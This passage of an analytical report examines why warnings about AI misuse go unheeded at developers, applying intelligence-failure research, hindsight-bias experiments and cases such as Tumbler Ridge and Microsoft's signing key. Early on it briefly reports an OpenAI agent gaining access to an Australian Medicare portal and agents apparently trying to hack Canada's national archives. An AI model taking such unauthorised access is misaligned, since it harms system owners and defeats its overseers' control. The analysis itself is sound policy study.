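These rules would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025 either. She had not yet hurt anyone, and California's 24-hour deadline applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred. This generally limits incident reporting as a source of warnings, since investigators are most useful before harm happens. The lapsed Canadian bill came closest to covering warnings because it included likely harm, but OpenAI would still have had to judge how likely an attack was.

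A much lower legal threshold for reporting would swamp California's emergency office with false alarms, just as unreviewed referrals would swamp the police. Legislators could more safely require developers to report stolen weights, because such thefts are rare and a developer can usually confirm one without reading customers' conversations.

Developers can be slow to warn a government even when its own systems are affected. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents, rather than a hostile user, had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but did not tell Australia until 10 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, Altman later said of OpenAI's disclosures in general that "We have not been as fast as we would have liked", and that the company needed to understand enormous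 activity logs and work with the affected organisations.

Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI, told the Canadian government on 28 September about apparent attempts by AI agents to hack the national archives in May and June, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Transluce couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. The government said it had found no sign that its systems were compromised.

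The White House's AI task force is working on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. In November, it also discussed how to let infrastructure companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### Antitrust fears

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that raise prices, limit supply or shut out customers. Two developers can probably exchange the internet addresses of fraudulent accounts without violating it. Just Security expects such narrow sharing to survive a court's scrutiny, but says lawyers would still have to examine each case. Developers take a bigger risk if they agree to refuse the same customer, charge more for new accounts or delay their next models.

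In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission tried to reassure companies that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. But their statement excluded information that could reveal important business details or affect prices, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. A developer that describes how it detects copiers may easily reveal something about its customers, costs or products.

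In late 2024, the same two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left companies less certain. They took comments on possible new ones until 24 April 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but by late July they had not issued guidance on AI security. A company can ask regulators about a specific plan, but an answer often takes months, which is too slow to help a researcher who has just found a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model.

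Antitrust law may not be the whole reason for the silence. Just Security calls it a central factor but accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Its authors work for the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill that would give developers more protection, so they have a stake in the argument. OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan network shows that the law doesn't prevent every useful warning. Still, Meserole's testimony is good evidence that antitrust fears kept the Forum's members from discussing countermeasures.

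### Privacy and liability

Warnings about users often contain personal information. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts what covered providers can voluntarily disclose about their users' messages, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Developers can avoid sharing some information by exchanging hashes, the digital fingerprints that child-protection tools use to match files. Two companies can compare hashes to find email addresses they both hold without sending each other their customer lists.

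Matching addresses and prompt hashes across developers works poorly against a careful adversary. Someone who uses a different disposable address with each developer will produce no address matches, and changing one letter of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash. To recognise such a user, developers would need to compare payment patterns, timing or the style of requests, which would also reveal more about honest customers.

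A developer may also worry that a customer will sue if it wrongly tells competitors that the customer is a criminal. A correct warning can cause legal trouble for the company that receives it, because it proves that the company knew of the danger. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits depend heavily on what OpenAI's staff knew before the shooting.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. It protects American companies from antitrust claims and other liability when they share certain information about cyber threats with each other or the government. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

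CISA 2015, the US law on sharing cyber threat information, was written to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and on 12 November Congress restored it until the end of January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. After another brief lapse, Congress extended it to September 2026 and later to 11 December. That was still the expiry date in late November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

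Companies can still share information during a lapse, but the law won't protect them, and their lawyers may tell them to wait. Industry groups say the administration has made clear that Gold Eagle also depends on the law, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

Many legislators want a longer extension. The House has passed a defence bill that would keep the law in force until 2035, and 35 business associations support that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal also address free speech.

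Renewing the law would give AI developers only partial protection, because Congress wrote it for conventional cybersecurity. It probably covers a warning about stolen API keys, but it may not cover one about paying customers who send millions of questions to train a rival model, or about a model's ability to help design a virus.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill that the Law Reform Institute supports, would cover such warnings. Two senators and two representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would protect companies that work together against six kinds of AI security risk, including distillation by Chinese companies when it seriously threatens national security. It would also let companies agree to delay a dangerous model if they notified the Justice Department first.

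Companies could abuse this last power by using a safety concern as cover for holding back products and keeping prices high. Under the bill, they would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. That safeguard is sensible, but it could make cautious lawyers hesitate over coordinated delays. For ordinary warnings about fraudulent accounts, the bill would make legal advice much simpler.

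## What does the study of intelligence failure explain?

Better channels and clearer laws can help a warning reach someone with authority, but they can't make that person act. Scholars have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly in cases where an enemy took a government by surprise. They broadly agree that warning signs existed in most of these cases, but disagree about whether anyone could have read the signs correctly at the time and who was at fault when nobody acted.

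### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) tried to explain how a country with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She started from the premise that the evidence included true signals of an attack on Hawaii. It also included much of what she called noise, evidence that was irrelevant or pointed somewhere else. Nobody had a reliable way to tell the two apart before the attack, so even careful, well-informed analysts could have missed the signals.

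Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, some reports suggested that Japan might strike Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Earlier false alarms had also made America less alert. A reviewer at an AI developer has a similar problem when a real threat arrives among thousands of fictional murder scenes and angry jokes.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Erik Dahl disputes Wohlstetter's first premise, that attacks succeed because important warnings get lost in noise. According to a review from Air University Press, he concludes that the Americans had too little tactical intelligence about Hawaii and that their leaders reacted poorly to what they had. Dahl argues that broad strategic warnings are seldom enough, and that governments prevent attacks when they have a precise tactical warning and their decision-makers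 are receptive, meaning ready to believe the warning and act on it. If either is missing, he argues, the attack will probably succeed.

Dahl also studied terrorism, including the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a failed plot against New York City in 1993. The failed plot lets him check whether the authorities had something there that they lacked in the other cases. But a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly points out that he doesn't consider a difference between his military and terrorism cases. Military commanders are used to deploying forces under uncertainty, while police officers usually need evidence about a particular person before they can do much. Police may therefore need a more specific warning than commanders do.

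### How to tell noise from missing detail

Wohlstetter and Dahl disagree about what the evidence contained, and a little probability theory makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose that analysts expect an attack somewhere and want to know whether the target is Hawaii. A new piece of evidence should change their view as follows:

new odds of Hawaii = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the target is Hawaii ÷ chance of it if the target is elsewhere)

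Suppose the analysts start by giving Hawaii a 10 per cent chance of being the target, or odds of 1 to 9. They learn that Japanese embassies are burning their code books. This is strong evidence of war, but Japan would do it whatever the target, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Hawaii stays at 10 per cent. Next they intercept a request for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor. If that request is four times as likely when Hawaii is the target, the odds rise to 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent.

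Wohlstetter's view implies that the files held enough evidence like the request about the ships but analysts couldn't pick it out, whereas Dahl's implies that most of the evidence was like the burning code books. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, but the Americans misinterpreted it. So there was a useful signal to find, as Wohlstetter held, but the finding also partly supports Dahl, because silence alone can't show where a fleet is going.

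The best test would be to give the complete evidence to experienced analysts who don't know what happened. If they can identify Hawaii as the target once someone has removed the irrelevant reports, noise was the main problem. If they still can't, the evidence lacked detail. Pearl Harbor is too famous for this test, but an AI developer could run it on old cases by mixing the full records of users who later attacked someone with those of similar users who didn't, and asking outside reviewers to find the attackers.

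The result would matter because the two problems need different remedies. A developer whose staff miss clear cases in a crowded queue should sort its alerts better. If even the full records don't identify the attackers, better sorting won't help, and the developer would have to collect more information about its users, which would reduce their privacy.

### Why Betts thinks some failures are inevitable

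Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, puts most of the blame on the people who receive intelligence. Evidence about an enemy is ambiguous, so analysts can't offer certainty. Busy leaders with opinions of their own have to interpret it, and they "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". Reforms that prevent one kind of mistake tend to encourage another, so Betts concludes that no reorganisation can eliminate intelligence failures. Decades later, he still held that "failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end" (quoted in a CIA review of his later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*).

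A rule that would help prevent one intelligence failure can contribute to another. Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973, officials disregarded warning signs because they contradicted finished intelligence reports that played down the chance of war. During the Cyprus crisis of 1974, according to a Senate committee that Betts cites, American leaders paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to refined analysis. A rule that leaders should trust the finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

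After the 1973 war, Israelis proposed several reforms, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. Betts matched each proposal to something the United States had already tried, but American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

Some reformers want experts with different views to argue in front of the decision-maker. Betts objects that this strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and that a leader who isn't an expert will struggle to choose between them. OpenAI seems to have had such a debate over the Tumbler Ridge account, and by its own later criteria it reached the wrong decision. Decision-makers also have little time. Even as a junior member of the National Security Council's staff, Betts never had time to read all the intelligence relevant to his work.

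Betts's argument doesn't excuse any particular failure, though. Some road accidents are inevitable, but a court can still find that one driver was careless. A company also can't use the argument to estimate how many failures to expect, so executives could cite it whether they ignored one warning in a hundred or half of them.

### How beliefs shape what people see

*Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) examines why the CIA was slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall in 1979, and why American intelligence misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war. Jervis found that the analysts' own expectations were a major cause of these failures. He argues that people have to rely on what they already believe to make sense of a mass of confusing reports. They then read ambiguous evidence as confirming those beliefs, so they can reason sensibly and still be wrong.

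Jervis rejects the common explanation that the Bush administration pressured analysts into their conclusions about Iraq. He thinks the analysts made serious errors, but that at several points their interpretation explained the information better than the correct one did. Better analysis would have made them less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's national estimates in 1962, similarly explained that his colleagues missed the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba because they couldn't believe Khrushchev would make such a mistake. American planners in 1941 likewise had trouble believing Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win. In both cases the enemy's plan really was bad, and analysts who expected good judgement were surprised.

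Jervis's work qualifies Dahl's. Officials in Washington readily believed the estimates of Iraq's weapons, which were wrong, so being ready to believe warnings helps only if the warnings are usually sound.

### Warning as persuasion

Christoph Meyer and his co-authors think that scholars have put too much blame on the people who receive warnings. In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) criticise research on the warning-response gap for overemphasising political will and treating the warning itself as unproblematic. They want to distinguish actual warnings from signs and indications, and on a strict definition some famous "ignored warnings" may not count as warnings.

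In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) ask when a warning gets policymakers to pay attention, change their minds and take action. A warning can get their attention without changing their minds or leading them to act. They argue that success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between the source and the recipient. So an official may accept a warning from a trusted colleague and dismiss the same facts from a stranger. In *Warning about war*, they compare how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations handled warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014.

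In the invented travel agency case, the investigator could have written "Cluster of twenty accounts, credential phishing, medium severity" or "This group will probably steal passwords from staff at four hotel chains before Easter. We should ban all twenty accounts today." The facts are the same, but a busy head of enforcement is more likely to act on the second message. American intelligence officers also treat persuading decision-makers as part of the job. Proctor (2024) lists "explicit warning" as one of four warning functions and describes it as communicating purposely and persuasively with the people who have the authority to act.

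Saying a warning failed because it was unpersuasive is circular if "unpersuasive" just means that nobody acted. Dahl's "receptivity" has the same weakness. To avoid this, researchers have to judge how persuasive the message was, or how receptive the recipient was, without looking at what happened next. They could also show comparable decision-makers the same facts in different words or from different senders. If the response hardly changed, the sender would be less likely to be at fault.

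### The Israeli alarm of May 1973

People can lose credibility when their warnings prove wrong. In May 1973, the Israeli command considered an attack more likely than it did in October. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger seriously and lost credibility with his colleagues when no attack came. According to information Betts received from the historian Michael Handel, Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. He couldn't persuade them in October, when he was right.

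In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz claims that when a threat fails to appear, people trust the next warning less. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that researchers had already found that false alarms cause people to respond this way in health care and systems monitoring. In laboratory experiments where half or more of the alarms were false, most participants ignored many of them. They ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was real.

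Alert fatigue affects how a reviewer treats every alert in a queue, but in Elazar's case people lost trust in one person. Investigators can therefore follow the advice to be more persuasive only so far. An investigator who writes every message as forcefully as the second one about the travel agency will get quick action at first, but her colleagues may stop listening after several of the groups she warned about don't attack.

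A sceptic doesn't take the same risk. Betts repeats a story about a retired British Foreign Office researcher who said that people brought him predictions of war year after year from 1903 to 1950. He said he denied every one and was "only wrong twice", presumably about the two world wars. If he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96 per cent of the time.

### How the explanations fit the AI cases

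The table compares each explanation with what is publicly known about AI developers. Some of the "known facts" are company claims or allegations.

| Explanation | What one would expect at a developer | Do the known facts fit? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wohlstetter: noise | Staff overlook true alerts among false ones | Yes for the alleged backlog at OpenAI; no for Tumbler Ridge, where staff read and debated the posts | Records showing that reviewers promptly opened most of the cases they got wrong |
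| Betts: leaders dismiss good estimates | Investigators recommend a measure and their superiors refuse | Yes for Tumbler Ridge, if investigators did recommend a referral, as the plaintiffs allege | Files showing that superiors nearly always accept such recommendations |
| Jervis: existing beliefs | Staff explain odd evidence in the way they already expect | Possibly, for Google's first view of Linwei Ding's upload and OpenAI's view of its 2023 intruder | Notes from the time showing that staff seriously tested other explanations |
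| Dahl: specificity and receptivity | Warnings about particular accounts get quick action; general ones don't | Mostly, though Anthropic built its ASL-3 controls without any publicly known theft of its weights | More costly measures that followed general warnings alone, or inaction on precise warnings that leaders believed |
| Meyer and colleagues: persuasion | The response depends on who presents the facts and how | Unknown, because Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and the investigators' messages on Tumbler Ridge aren't public | The same response whoever presents the facts |
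| Breznitz: lost credibility | Warnings have less effect after false alarms | Unknown; no developer has published evidence | An equally strong response after many false alarms |

Dahl's explanation fits the most cases. Anthropic has banned many accounts within days of identifying them, while no developer has built the isolated network that RAND said was necessary to keep out the most capable states. But cost could also explain this difference. Developers can usually respond to a specific warning with a ban, which is cheap, while responding to a general one may take years of expensive work. A precise warning that required an expensive response would be a better test. The Tumbler Ridge case comes close, because the warning concerned one user and a referral would have reduced her privacy, but the warning didn't include a date.

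The table also shows how little the public can know about what happened inside these companies. Jervis's explanation could apply to the executives who believed that the intruder at OpenAI had no ties to a foreign government. To confirm that it does, someone would need to know what evidence the executives had and whether they would have interpreted it differently if they'd had other expectations.

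None of the six explanations accounts for the copying of Claude, which continued even though Anthropic believed its investigators and acted on what they found. Scholars of surprise attack mostly study whether a government prepared before the enemy struck, and they say less about an adversary who soon returns with new accounts.

### Fischhoff's hindsight experiments

Anyone who judges these cases today knows how they ended, and that knowledge changes how the evidence looks. Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (first published in 1975, reprinted as Fischhoff 2003). In the first experiment, volunteers read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group didn't learn how the event ended. Four other groups each read a different outcome, so three of the four received false information. Everyone then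 estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

| Outcome of the war | Average estimate without knowing the outcome | Average estimate after reading that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

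Fischhoff repeated the test with other events and groups, which gave him 24 comparisons. In all 24, people rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points. They also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

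In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had read an outcome to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points higher than people who didn't know it. In a third, volunteers who had read the outcome guessed how other students who hadn't read it had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. People apparently couldn't ignore the outcome, even when he told them to.

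Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful 2021 replication of the second experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed replications from 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the original paper suggests.

The effect is a serious problem for anyone judging the Tumbler Ridge case. A juror deciding what OpenAI's staff should have seen in June 2025 would face much the same task as Fischhoff's second group. In his first experiment, learning that something had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds, and the increase was larger for unlikely events. Suppose a reviewer in June 2025 would have put the chance of an attack at 0.6 per cent. If hindsight doubled the odds, she might now say 1.2 per cent. If the threshold for referral were 1 per cent, a defensible decision not to refer would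 then look like a mistake.

*Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) discusses a similar case. In the spring of 1974, an Oregon prison warden gave an overnight pass to Carl Bowles, a convicted murderer whose model behaviour in prison seemed to be evidence that he could be trusted. Bowles fled, and later kidnapped and probably murdered a couple. After the escape, a local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he couldn't be trusted.

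Fischhoff argued that a good decision can have a terrible result. A warden would do better to accept that he can't reliably predict what prisoners will do, and to redesign the system of passes accordingly. He would learn nothing useful if he concluded only that he shouldn't release prisoners who are obviously going to escape.

Hindsight can also mislead people about whether a warning existed. After an attack, a worried remark in a meeting may look like a clear prediction. Meyer and his co-authors devote a chapter of their book to misidentified warnings and hindsight bias. To avoid this, an inquiry should start from what people wrote at the time and give less weight to what they remember.

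### Warnings that nobody investigates

The public also sees a biased sample of cases. When a company ignores a warning and nothing happens, there is usually no lawsuit, leak or inquiry to reveal it, as there may be when eight people die. Jervis calls looking only at failures "searching on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the result one is trying to explain. Without comparable successes, nobody can tell whether the apparent cause of a failure was also present when things went well.

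Suppose that a developer's investigators send its executives 1,000 warnings in a year, 100 of which are correct. (These figures are invented.)

| | Executives act | Executives ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong warnings | 180 | 720 |

Only the 20 correct warnings that executives ignored end in disaster, so only those lead to inquiries. Every inquiry therefore finds that executives ignored a correct warning. A newspaper could truthfully report this pattern in all 20 cases, even though the executives acted on 80 per cent of correct warnings. The executives would also have struggled to know which warnings deserved attention, because about 97 per cent of those they ignored were wrong.

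Each inquiry would look the same at a much worse company whose executives ignored 90 of the 100 correct warnings. That company would have more inquiries, but outsiders could work out the share of correct warnings it ignored only if they knew how many it had received.

Developers' own reports have the opposite bias, because companies choose to publish cases in which they acted. Combining those reports with the disasters doesn't cancel out the two biases, because the number of publicly known successes depends on how much companies publish, while the number of known failures depends on leaks, lawsuits and luck.

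The public record therefore supports the claim that developers sometimes fail to act adequately on correct warnings, but it doesn't show that they often do. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to start with the warnings, for example by drawing a few hundred old ones at random from a developer's files. She could judge how sound each was without knowing the outcome, and only then find out what the company did. Some uncertainty would remain, because a ban that prevented an attack can look like a response to a false alarm.

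### How a developer differs from a state

Theories of surprise attack assume that the enemy has a plan. The Japanese fleet that attacked Pearl Harbor was already at sea by the end of November 1941, and better intelligence could in principle have found it. A person who describes violence to a chatbot may not have decided anything yet. If so, the investigator has no hidden plan to uncover and has to predict what that person will choose to do months later.

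A developer also usually risks less than a government by acting on a warning. A government that expects an invasion may have to call up its reserves, which is expensive and could itself alarm the enemy. A developer can ban a suspicious account and restore it the next day if the user was innocent. The harm done by false alarms is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer that fails to ban someone, though it is a better one for not referring a user to the police or isolating a data centre, since neither is easy to undo.

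A government that ignores a warning of invasion risks its own survival, while a developer that ignores a warning about a violent user mostly endangers strangers. A developer's failures could therefore result more from incentives than from the errors of judgement that Betts and Jervis describe.

Developers have far more cases to learn from than the governments in these studies. States rarely face invasion, so scholars have only a few dozen famous cases to study. A large developer bans thousands of accounts and can see how many of the users return, which kinds of warning led to action and how long each decision took. It could use these records to test several of these explanations within a year.

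## How do incentives and organisation stop warnings from being acted on?

An executive can believe a warning and still fail to act on it, because acting would hurt her own interests and ignoring it would not. Or she may never hear the warning, because the people who know about the danger work in separate departments or are afraid to speak. Researchers have learned most about these problems from detailed official inquiries into accidents and security failures. The public knows much less about AI developers, mostly from former employees and unnamed sources.

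### Knowledge that nobody puts together

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the sociologist Barry Turner drew on public inquiries to describe an "incubation period" before disasters, in which small events contradict what people believe about a danger but nobody connects them. In one of his cases, an express train hit a road transporter on an automatic level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, killing eleven people. The warning lights came on only 24 seconds before the train arrived, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. Railway engineers knew how short the warning was and the haulage crew knew how slow their vehicle was, but nobody in the convoy had put the two facts together.

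In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the attacks of 11 September 2001. For example, the CIA learned in early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers, had a US visa, but didn't put him on a watch list until August 2001. Zegart blames the agencies' structures, cultures and career incentives more than individual mistakes. Her count benefits from hindsight, since officers at the time didn't know which of many names would matter.

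The Tumbler Ridge case fits Turner's description closely. Police knew about Jesse Van Rootselaar's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI knew what she had written to ChatGPT. The danger probably looked smaller to OpenAI's staff than it would have to someone who had seen both records. But fragmented knowledge can't fully explain why OpenAI didn't alert the police, because employees who had read the conversations reportedly wanted to.

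### Risks that come to seem normal

Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, engineers had found on several flights that hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage. Each time, the engineers studied it and decided that the seals still had enough safety margin, and the next shuttle came back safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept something that their own standard once treated as a fault.

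The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their data, the company's managers withdrew the advice, and seven astronauts died the next day. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch did not hear about the argument beforehand. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to describe how departments, ranks and paperwork can keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything.

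Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, which had slowly come to permit a dangerous launch. She had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

An AI developer could drift in the same way. For example, investigators who see banned users return every week may stop treating a return as a failure. Anthropic evidently hadn't accepted returns as normal, because it reported them publicly and tightened its identity checks, though it does describe operations as "disrupted" even when the operator was back within days. Its decision to exclude many insiders from its security standard isn't a good example of drift either, because it was deliberate and made in writing. Better evidence would be a series of internal reviews that rated the same kind of incident as less and less serious, but no developer has published one.

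### Why employees stay quiet

*Organizational Silence*, by Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000), argues that employees often don't tell their superiors about problems they know of, and that this silence spreads when they come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Managers encourage that belief when they react badly to criticism or assume that they know best. In a later study by Morrison, Milliken and Patricia Hewlin, 85 per cent of the 40 employees interviewed said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

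In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of NASA's space shuttle Columbia during launch. The engineer Rodney Rocha wanted pictures of the wing, but managers decided against asking for them. He wrote an email saying this was the wrong decision and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

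The clearest claim of this kind about an AI developer concerns xAI, Elon Musk's company that created the chatbot Grok. The Decoder, citing The Verge, quotes a former employee as saying, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." One unnamed person's complaint is not enough to establish how common such fear was.

In the best-known AI cases, someone did raise concerns. Reviewers at OpenAI reportedly argued for a referral, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote to the company's board. These cases don't show that silence is rare at AI developers, because an unsent email rarely appears in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The public knows about Rocha's unsent email only because investigators examined NASA's records after seven people had died.

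### The signing key that Microsoft didn't retire

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use the term "predictable surprise" for a disaster that leaders had all the information they needed to foresee. Leaders put off preventing it because the cost of prevention is certain and immediate, while the benefit is uncertain, comes later and often goes to someone else. Managers also get little credit for preventing an attack.

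In 2021, Microsoft chose to stop replacing one type of signing key after the manual replacement procedure contributed to a major outage, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). A signing key is a secret that a company uses to issue tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in. Companies replace their keys regularly because anyone who steals one can forge tokens. According to the review, Microsoft had created one key of this type in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but had no automatic alert to tell staff that a key was too old.

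In May 2023, a group that the Board links to China began using the stolen key to read other people's email. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it also open business and government accounts. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

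An outage hurts Microsoft at once and every customer notices it, whereas an old key does no harm until someone steals it and uses it to take customers' mail. The Board, a US government panel that reviewed major cyber incidents, concluded that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It made that judgment knowing that the breach had happened, but it also found that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked, and that comparison depends much less on hindsight.

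The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its email on 15 June 2023. The next day they saw several alerts from a detection rule the department had built and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule had raised false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service, so a customer without that service couldn't have set up the same alert.

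Microsoft was also slow to admit a mistake publicly. In September 2023, it published a probable explanation of how the group had got the key, but soon realised it had no evidence for part of that explanation. It acknowledged this to the Board in November but didn't correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. Its president later accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had cited, according to WFDD, a public radio station.

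The Board's review doesn't mention anyone at Microsoft warning about this particular key, so the case shows how a company can fail to build an alert, not how it can ignore a warning.

If developers follow the same pattern, they will give up more to protect themselves than to protect strangers. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic accepted a drawback for all its customers when it began showing them only summaries of Claude's reasoning, to prevent copying that threatens its own sales. But it also runs biological classifiers that sometimes block honest scientists, and these mostly protect people who aren't its customers. Its slow progress towards isolated data centres fits the pattern better, although Anthropic delayed that work partly to finish more ordinary security work.

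### A login flaw and a government contract

Companies often let a product's manager decide what to do about warnings about it. The manager knows the product well, but the company may judge her on sales or launch dates. Andrew Harris ran into this problem at Microsoft, according to a June 2024 investigation by ProPublica, an American newsroom.

Harris investigated break-ins at Microsoft's most sensitive customers. After an attack on a technology company in 2016, he found a weakness in a Microsoft program that let employees log on once to use nearly all their work software. An intruder who had already broken into a customer's own server could steal a key from it, forge logins and enter the customer's cloud accounts, leaving almost no trace.

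Harris reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides what flaws the company needs to fix. The center declined to act because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's server, which it considered the "security boundary". Former employees told ProPublica this term had no formal definition at the time. They also said the center was understaffed and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month, so its employees learned to look for reasons not to fix flaws.

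Harris then suggested to the product's managers that Microsoft tell customers to turn off the single logon until it had a permanent fix. He says that everyone agreed the flaw was a huge issue but refused to move quickly. By his account, one manager feared that a public warning would help attackers. The manager also worried that turning off the single logon would inconvenience the federal government and hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. It would also have removed an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose users had to log on twice. Harris recalls being told that this "was a business decision, not a technical one".

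Former employees said Microsoft tied product managers' pay to new features that brought in revenue. Nate Warfield, who worked at the response center, said people in the cloud division won promotions for launching something new rather than for fixing security bugs.

Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian state hackers hid malicious code in another company's software updates. Once inside their victims' networks, they used the weakness Harris had found to steal data from several federal agencies. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the single logon, as he had proposed three years earlier.

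Microsoft didn't dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". Its president, Brad Smith, had told senators in 2021 that the hackers used the technique in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then.

Three former colleagues remember Harris complaining about the decision at the time. This supports his claim that he gave the warning, but doesn't confirm the managers' exact reasons. Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and the two managers he named didn't return ProPublica's calls.

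The same question about authority is central to the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. The families allege that OpenAI's public relations staff overruled its investigators, which OpenAI denies. Who had the final say is clearer at xAI.

### xAI and the Grok images

In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X found that they could tag Grok under someone's photo and ask it to undress that person, and Grok would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. At that rate, each day of delay in stopping it would have allowed roughly 270,000 more images.

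People outside xAI had seen the danger months earlier. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), which 14 other groups also signed, concerned an xAI app with a "spicy" mode that could make nude videos. The app didn't offer that mode for real photos that users uploaded, but the groups warned that xAI could remove this limit at any moment and that doing so would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Users eventually made such deepfakes in large numbers with a somewhat different feature, image editing on X, but the groups were right about the harm and its cause. They addressed their letter to regulators and prosecutors, so people at xAI may not have read it.

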